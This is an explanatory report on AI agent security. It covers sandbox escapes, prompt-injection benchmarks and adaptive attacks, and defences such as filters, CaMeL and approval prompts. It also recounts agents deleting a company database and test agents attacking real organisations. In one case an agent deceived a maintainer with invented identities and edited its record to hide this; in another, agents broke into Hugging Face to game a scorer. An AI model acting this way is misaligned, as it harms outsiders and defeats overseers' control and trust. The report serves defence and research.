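Sandboxing worked only where developers had applied it throughout. Nanobot's sandbox stopped all five attacks on the computer and the agent's files, while small mistakes let attackers change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's hidden instructions. NemoClaw's sandbox encloses the whole agent, which protected most of the computer. However, all seven attacks on tool calls and on the separation of users, skills and memory still worked because they took place inside the sandbox. Agents can also escape a sandbox by writing files that trusted programs outside it later run. This was the main method in a review of seven escapes from coding agents' sandboxes, described by Adversa AI.

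The main results come from an open-weight Qwen model, and the choice of model made more difference than Pirch and colleagues suggest. When they switched OpenClaw to GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked without changes. The researchers stopped adapting attacks to save money, but a real attacker would have adapted the other 11. On IronClaw, 6 of the 7 successful attacks still worked with GPT-5.5, so the software needs fixing even with a better model.

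### Old flaws with more to reach

The four July findings have different causes, though *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) argues that they share one flaw. They do share a lesson about giving software broad access. Only MemGhost works by prompt injection, so a perfect cure for prompt injection would have prevented only that one. The fake click got through because ordinary code lacked a check, the backdoor was in the model before it read anything, and the connector study didn't involve an attack.

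Many of these risks are familiar from older software. Browser extensions and phone apps could already turn hostile after an update, and a program that acts on a forged request is an example of the long-known "confused deputy" problem. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same point about the web. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent that can use both sites may carry the data across. These flaws now do more damage because one agent can reach a user's email, files and bank account.

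The Frontier Model Forum says agents pose a new class of problems that existing security frameworks weren't designed for. Pirch and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that many of the holes they found have fixes already known from operating systems, and that combining the protections the four agents already have would help.

Each view is right about part of the problem. Developers know how to check a click or protect a log, but they have much less experience with an attack made of a plausible sentence, which an agent can store, reword and pass on. An administrator can look up which version of a program was compromised and replace it, but can't look up every place where an agent has copied a false account number, such as a supplier list and several emails.

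## Harm done by agents when no one attacks them

Agents can also do damage when nobody has planted anything for them to read. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, used a single command to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

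The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent had found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting the storage that held the data. It used an access token it had come across, and nobody at PocketOS had realised that the token allowed this. Part of this account comes from the agent's later explanation, which is weak evidence because a model can write a convincing reason for an action regardless of what caused it. PocketOS eventually got its data back.

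The agent misjudged a routine task, but two other mistakes made the result much worse. The token gave more access than the job needed, and the cloud provider, Railway, let one command wipe the backups too. With a narrower token, the agent would probably have received an error message.

Other owners have had similar accidents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports an accident involving junctions, which make one folder appear inside another. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of agents doing harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security products, and a count of accidents is a poor guide to risk without the number of runs that caused no harm.

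An agent can cause harm without being attacked if it misreads what its owner wants, keeps trying when a task has no permitted solution, or works towards a high score instead of the purpose behind the score. The most detailed records of these failures come from tests of hacking ability in the summer of 2026.

### Persistence at a hard task

Before a model goes on sale, developers and governments test how well it can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in such tests had acted against real people or organisations.

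AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates are uncertain because most of the actions were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

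That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

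AISI's set-up made this behaviour easier. The institute gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. It didn't tell the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and nobody was watching the runs live. The security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

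In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, so its only apparent options were to give up or break the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't explain every case, because some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI regards the deception as a by-product of pursuing the goal. It can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

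### Mistaking the internet for an exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The company found the six runs when it reviewed 141,006 of them after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

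In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but continued. In two of the runs, it continued because it assumed the company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public store, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into a company's systems and stopped once it determined that its target was real.

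Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Since September, it has instead said that it thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and it calls their behaviour reckless. Its best evidence comes from restarting Mythos 5 partway through the incident with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

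Anthropic then built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Before doing so, the newer models always wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would act this way against a real target. Anthropic has also found a fourth incident, from January, and has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to investigate all four.

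Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. One of its models had attacked another company's service after Irregular, the firm running the test, mistakenly left internet access open, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A letter to Meta two days later, published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), questioned the company's containment and monitoring.

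Irregular had also built the exercises in Anthropic's incidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports another Irregular test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. The open connections are therefore largely one contractor's problem, but it is harder to blame Irregular for the models' behaviour, because models from three developers all attacked outsiders when they could.

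### Breaking into Hugging Face for a better score

The largest of the incidents happened in July, during OpenAI's own tests. Agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. An unreleased research model led the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, a user's account on another service, and 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

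Reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading, drove the agents' behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. During the incident, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198.

The agents soon found a way to produce answers without doing the tasks, but their messages show they worried that the scoring program would reject these answers. METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check that worried the agents, so the break-in didn't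 improve their scores.

Training may have encouraged this, because OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for similar cheating. One agent was supposed to recreate a program but got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward.

OpenAI also missed several chances to intervene. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and it said so publicly a day later.

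OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and delayed its Astra model. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve its documents.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board in the week that the outside researchers examined, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, but it carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

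These records don't establish how much the agents influenced each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that joined may therefore have needed little persuasion to cheat.

Controlled experiments can separate the influence of other agents from an agent's prior inclination to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code that forced the faulty test to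 pass. In most experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled as accepted or rejected by the system.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a notice that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
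| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| Unlabelled work from six neighbours, at least one of whom cheated | 44% |
| Unlabelled work from six neighbours, none of whom cheated | 2% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The 33% is surprising because those agents had no cheat to copy. Vaid traced their cheating to the notice about acceptance. When the record was empty, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading the notice, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that hadn't seen it.

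Agents seem to have treated the "accepted" label as permission. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still copied it when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The cheat also showed them working code that passed, which would explain why rejecting it gave only partial protection. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat was accepted. When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 82% when the record showed the cheat as accepted.

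The last two rows of the table come from networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a different experiment, which took place within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Vaid's results therefore leave it unclear how long the influence lasts.

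Whether agents cheat also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Forcing a test to pass is also much less serious than breaking into a company, so the percentages can't predict how many agents would join an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

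### Artificial tests and real victims

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the alarm over the summer's incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks that talk of agents going rogue obscures the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that some commentators even suspected a publicity stunt. That seems unlikely, since the incidents led to a subpoena and delayed a product.

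Good evidence supports Mitchell's objection. The agents had instructions to attack something, and their usual safeguards were missing. OpenAI later found that using the harness and instructions of its public product could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to the probably very small chance that the building firm's mail agent will break into a stranger's server.

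Although the tests were artificial, they affected real systems whose owners had never agreed to take part, including Hugging Face's servers and the database that Opus 4.7 got into. The test conditions will recur because developers deliberately remove safeguards to measure what each new model can do. Accidents also happen without these conditions, as one did at PocketOS, which was using a commercial coding agent for routine work.

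Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, told Scientific American that the developers have multibillion-dollar incentives to prevent such behaviour and still can't. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is wary of treating the incidents as one problem. OpenAI's agents found a way out, while Anthropic's and Meta's had internet access by accident and AISI's had it by design. Martin says nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases.

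Better monitoring would probably have caught much of this. OpenAI says its current system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But when Anthropic tried similar monitors on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they classified the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning.

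## Defences and what they cost in usefulness

The owner of the building firm can protect the mail agent in two ways. She can make a hijacking less likely, by using a model trained to resist planted instructions or a filter that screens the mail. She can also assume that an attacker will sometimes take control, and limit what the agent can do then. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first kind of control probabilistic and the second deterministic. Training and filters work most of the time, while a payment limit set outside the model applies no matter what the model has read.

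Filters and limits on an agent's actions both make it less useful. A filter holds back some legitimate emails, and a payment limit delays the largest legitimate bills. An agent that refused every task would be perfectly secure, so a test of a defence has to measure how many tasks the agent completes as well as how many attacks succeed.

### Counting attacks and finished tasks

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves the goal. Researchers often measure it with *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 97 tasks in simulated office work, workplace chat, travel booking and banking. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while an attacker may want it to send as much money as possible to another account. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 test cases. An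 ordinary program then inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent did what the user or the attacker wanted, because the planted text might also mislead a language model acting as judge.

AgentDojo reports the attack success rate alongside two measures of usefulness. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent finishes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it finishes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.

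In 2024, the models completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a filter reduced that rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they followed the attacker's instructions.

### Training the model and filtering its mail

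Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's rules come first, the user's requests come second, and text in an email has no authority. In adversarial training, developers plant malicious text in a simulated office, collect the examples that misled the model, and train it to finish the user's task despite them.

The model has to ignore the planted instruction but still use the rest of the email. One method, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine in *PIPETTE*, gives the model a score after each attacked practice task:

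score = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the model finished the user's task, and A is 1 if it carried out the attacker's task. Otherwise, each is 0. A model scores 0 if it pays the thief, or if it ignores the thief but then abandons the invoice. The score doesn't show which mistake to correct, and a model can learn to stop work whenever an email looks suspicious.

On AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks, He and colleagues measured this loss of usefulness. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, finished 62% of the tasks before adversarial training and between 49% and 61% afterwards, depending on the training method and the attacks used. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40% to between 15% and 30%. Models this small have little ability to spare, so a large commercial model may lose much less.

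This training is most likely to disrupt jobs in which legitimate instructions arrive as data. If the owner says "do whatever the foreman asks in this morning's email", a model that has learned not to follow instructions in emails may refuse, or ask about every item.

A classifier separate from the agent's model reads each incoming text and flags likely injections before the agent sees them, so a firm can add one without retraining anything. Some filters are crude. PromptGuard, for example, discards a whole email if it looks hostile (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*), so the agent can't answer the legitimate part.

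Even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can stop more honest emails than attacks, because nearly all mail is honest. Suppose the firm gets 10,000 emails a year, 10 of which contain injections. A filter that catches 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 9 attacks and about 100 honest emails. Somebody would have to read all the flagged emails, or about 100 messages from customers and suppliers would go unanswered.

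Filters that provide the same security can differ greatly in how much they reduce an agent's usefulness. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a test in which newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended agent. Two filters each cut this to 7.5%. The agent finished 40% of its tasks with one filter, a classifier called DeBERTa, and 90% with the other, PromptArmor (a research method, not the company of the same name). All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test cases, so the drop from 17.5% to 7.5% may be only four attacks, but the difference in finished tasks is too large to attribute to chance.

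Extra models also take time and money to run. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 33 needed more computation, 18 of them because they rely heavily on a second language model.

### Attackers who adapt

In the same test, no attacks taken from an existing benchmark succeeded, even with no defence. A fixed list of attacks becomes less useful as models improve, and it doesn't test what an attacker could do by studying a particular defence and trying to get round it.

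In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the defences had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks, which included automated searches and attempts by more than 500 people in an online contest, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences only changed the text given to the model, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Against these two, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

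The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, and some of their methods needed access to the model's internals, which a fraudster attacking a commercial agent wouldn't have. The 90% figure is therefore a poor forecast of ordinary crime. But the people in the contest succeeded in every scenario through ingenuity and trial and error.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a larger contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, offering $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly, and more capable models weren't reliably more resistant to attack. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the others.

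The contest's success rate depends heavily on whether we count attempts or user sessions. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the organisers report 12.7% because they divided by sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The 2025 models are now obsolete, and the contestants were skilled and competing for money, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary malicious email would succeed.

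Developers have responded by building stronger attackers of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described a model trained to find such weaknesses automatically so that the company could fix them before wider release. OpenAI said it built the model because human testing doesn't scale and its latest models had already reached the ceiling of commonly used robustness tests.

In November 2026, He and colleagues showed that training an agent on attacks from a tool that finds more weaknesses can leave it less safe than training it on attacks from a weaker tool. They ran two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that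 neither had seen. The most successful kind hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

Their explanation is that an attack tool tends to reuse a trick once it works, such as pretending that the user's task is already complete. Both tools earn rewards for variety, but those rewards measure differences in wording, so the tools can earn them by rephrasing the same trick. An agent trained on thousands of rephrasings learns to resist that trick but remains vulnerable to others.

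The percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The final test had 40 tasks, so the gap is between 19 hijacked tasks and 11. In the other three combinations of model and training method, the larger collection did worse by one task, worse by two, and better by one. Zorz adds that the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. Both copies had been trained, so the result doesn't mean that training is worse than no training.

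When He and colleagues rewarded their attack tool for finding new kinds of tricks, the resulting agents resisted attacks much better. Attackers who rewrote their text around 250 times per task hijacked at most 10% of the same 40 tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed 65% of tasks that contained no attack, slightly more than the original model.

*SecPO* (2026) reports a similar success with a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, trained on attacks that a program refined over many tries. Given 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task, attackers succeeded against it in 8.8% of tasks and against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model with the same purpose, in 78.8%. Both results come from the people who built the defence. Meta-SecAlign was among the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the new ones may also look weaker once outsiders test them.

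### Why a 1% success rate may be too high

Suppose that a planted email hijacks the firm's agent 1% of the time. It fails with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, 100 such emails all fail with probability 0.99^100, about 0.37. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. For a success rate p and n attempts, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1%, the attacker has better than even odds by the 69th email. To keep the total risk from 100 emails down to 1%, the rate for a single email would have to be about 0.01%.

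Attempts are independent when the result of one has no bearing on the next, but real attempts often aren't independent. If 1% of agents always fall for a certain email and the other 99% never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but sending the email 100 times to one firm's agent also succeeds with probability 1%, because that agent responds the same way every time. If an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are instead more likely to work than earlier ones.

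In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, would give a 38% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The rate after a hundred attempts was therefore far below the formula's figure, but still about thirteen times the rate for a single attempt. The formula was probably too high because some targets were much harder than others, so further attempts gained little once the easy ones had fallen.

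An attacker who doesn't mind which firm pays can also send the same email to 10,000 firms. At a 1% success rate, this would hijack 100 agents on average, whether or not the results are independent. But the actual number could vary more if all the firms use the same model with the same settings, because a given wording might then work on nearly all of them or on none.

Developers publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table gives some of Anthropic's results from 2026. The results for Opus 4.6 and for coding with Opus 4.8 come from two VentureBeat reports, and the comparison with Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

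| Model | What the agent was doing | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
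| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The same model can be nearly immune to hijacking in one job and easy to hijack in another, so a single rate for the model is of little use to a buyer. Figures from different cards also don't establish a trend. The rise in the coding rate from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for Opus 4.8 could mean that the newer model was easier to hijack, or that it faced a harder test.

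Browsing shows the largest improvement. Anthropic had professional attackers try to hijack Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments kept out of the model's training. According to VentureBeat, they succeeded about 31% of the time before safeguards were applied. The Decoder reports a rate of zero across 129 scenarios for Opus 5, though the two figures may differ partly because of the safeguards around the model. Even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what agents meet on the web, finding no successful attacks in 129 of them is compatible with a real failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

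According to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks succeeded almost 300 times as often as direct ones. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so these figures can't be used to judge whose agent is safer.

### Limits that hold after a hijacking

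If a determined attacker will get through eventually, the damage depends on what the agent can do at that moment. Controls outside the model don't depend on the wording of an email. Each one forbids some honest work along with the theft, because it can't tell the two apart. The Frontier Model Forum describes several:

| Limit | What it prevents | Work it slows or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, with access granted for one task and then withdrawn | A hijacked mail agent reaching the bank account | Daily chores, since somebody must grant the access again |
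| Browsing while logged out | A web page using the owner's accounts | Anything behind a login, such as checking a balance with a supplier |
| A sandbox | Damage to the rest of the computer | Changes to live files and systems, until someone moves the results across |
| Opening automatically only those web addresses that are already publicly indexed | Data leaving inside a made-up address | Following private links, such as a customer's shared folder |
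| A directory of vetted tools | A hostile connector reaching real data | Using a niche or brand-new tool before anyone has tested it |

The tests of OpenClaw and its rivals showed that a sandbox does not protect the data inside it. A mail agent needs the firm's mail inside the sandbox to work, so sandboxing the agent does not protect that mail.

In October 2025 Meta published a simple guideline for combining such limits, the Agents Rule of Two. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

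- it processes input that an attacker could have influenced;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If an agent needs all three, a person should approve its actions or check them in some other reliable way. Unlike Willison's lethal trifecta, the rule also covers harmful changes, such as deleting an order.

The invoice agent has all three properties, since it reads strangers' mail, sees the accounts and pays bills. The owner could satisfy the rule by restricting whose mail it reads, or by letting it prepare payments but not make them. Many of the jobs that people most want to hand over need all three properties, so following the rule makes agents less useful.

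An agent with only two of them can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads public comments and posts replies under the firm's name can publish something defamatory without access to private data. The rule is a quick way to find the most dangerous combinations, but the others still need to be checked separately.

### CaMeL, from the request to the payment

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is an attempt to let an agent handle hostile text and private data together without trusting the model to tell instructions from data. Edoardo Debenedetti, the lead author of *AgentDojo*, proposed it with other researchers in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it builds on a 2023 idea of Willison's, which splits the work between one model that plans and another that reads. For the timber merchant's bill, it would work roughly like this:

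1. The owner asks the agent to pay the merchant's latest bill if it matches the order. The planning model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the bill, extract the amount and order number, look up the order, compare the two amounts, and pay if they agree.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When it needs the amount from the email, it passes the email to the reading model. That model has no tools and can only return the piece of information that the program asked for.
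3. The interpreter stores each piece of information with a tag that records where it came from. It can therefore tell an account number in the firm's supplier list from one in today's email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which is also a piece of ordinary code. A sensible policy for payments would be that the account number must come from the supplier list. If it came from an email, the interpreter refuses to pay.

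If the email contains a planted instruction to send the money elsewhere, the reading model may well follow it. But the reading model can't call the payment tool or change the program, so the worst it can do is return a false value. If it returns the thief's account number, the tag shows where the number came from and the policy blocks the payment.

The protection depends on the policies. If the policy lets the amount come from an email, a fraudster who has seen the order can still send a convincing false bill. Someone also has to write a policy for every sensitive tool, and a builder is unlikely to do that in Python. Because the planning model reads the tool descriptions, a poisoned description could still influence the plan.

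In CaMeL's own evaluation on AgentDojo, only two injections were counted as successful, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines both. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, so whoever controlled the document controlled the payment. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's checking program mistook the attacker's quoted text for a successful attack. The paper treats such cases as the limit of any defence that tracks where data comes from. The payment case is a real limit, because knowing where data came from doesn't show whether the user was wrong to trust it.

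The paper also describes new runs of CaMeL with the policy checks on and off. With the checks off, separating the planner from the reader was not enough to stop injections, and 138 of 141 got through in one category of tests on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but finished far fewer tasks.

Other tests of CaMeL show the same pattern. In the small comparison of filters above, it had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but finished only 27.5% of tasks. *CapLite* (2026) tested it with small models and found that 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. CaMeL used an average of 93,700 tokens per task, more than three times the 28,000 used by an undefended agent, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

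*CapLite* also shows that a firm can get more tasks done by accepting more risk. CaMeL and the paper's own design, CapLite, both let no attacks through and finished about 29% of attacked tasks. Three other defences finished between 35% and 41% but let through between 214 and 676 attacks. CapLite used only 17,100 tokens, so part of CaMeL's token use comes from its particular design. Small models are also poor at writing programs, so a frontier model would probably lose less usefulness under CaMeL than these figures suggest.

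Some tasks don't fit the design however good the model is. The planner has to write the program before it sees any data, so it must already know what each tool's output will look like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the researchers had to add this information to all the tool descriptions before CaMeL was reasonably useful. They consider this a modest, one-time effort, which is fair for a fixed set of tools but less so for connectors that change every few weeks.

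Tasks are harder to protect when the next step depends on what the agent reads. The owner might ask it to do everything in the foreman's to-do email, find out why a program crashes, or follow a complaint through several messages and resolve it. A planner that can't read the email, the error message or the complaint can't plan the steps. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* found that most of the defences it reviewed can't support such tasks. CaMeL gains its security by giving up much of an agent's ability to react to the unexpected.

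### Approval fatigue

When a limit would block a useful action, developers usually compromise by having the agent ask its owner for approval. The Rule of Two relies on this for agents with all three properties, and a system like CaMeL can ask for approval instead of refusing a payment. Approval is flexible, but it slows every job that needs it and rules out any that must be done while the owner is asleep.

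People also stop paying attention to approval requests, which is known as approval fatigue. In Anthropic's coding study, only 13.6% of testers refused a plainly dangerous command, which suggests that approval fatigue can leave very little protection. Suppose an email gets the agent to request a harmful payment 1% of the time, and the owner refuses 13.6% of those requests. The success rate falls to 0.864%, and the chance that at least one of 100 independent emails succeeds falls from 63% to 58%. If the owner refused 90% of harmful requests, that chance would fall to about 10%.

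One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy appeared irreversible, so an owner asked to approve only those would see about one request for every 125 actions. This would save a lot of time, but owners might still approve dangerous actions. Even early in a session, before much fatigue could have built up, only about 17% of the coding testers refused the dangerous command.

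The content of the approval request may matter more. "Pay £480 to the timber merchant?" looks the same whether the account number is right or wrong. If the request also warned that the number came from today's email and differs from the one on file, the owner would know to check it. The tags in a system like CaMeL hold the information for such a warning, but an agent that reads everything as one text has no reliable record of it.

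The Frontier Model Forum points out that reviewing every action becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel and influence each other. The automated check that now vets actions in Claude Code isn't subject to the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But like the filters and the trained models, it is a probabilistic control that attackers can study and adapt to.

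## The same skills in attack and in defence

Payment limits, filters and approval requests don't help when the agent's owner is the attacker. Developers can't easily leave hacking ability out of an agent, because the skills that make it good at repairing software also make it good at breaking into systems. Such skills are called dual use because they can be used for both harm and protection.

### One method for repair and attack

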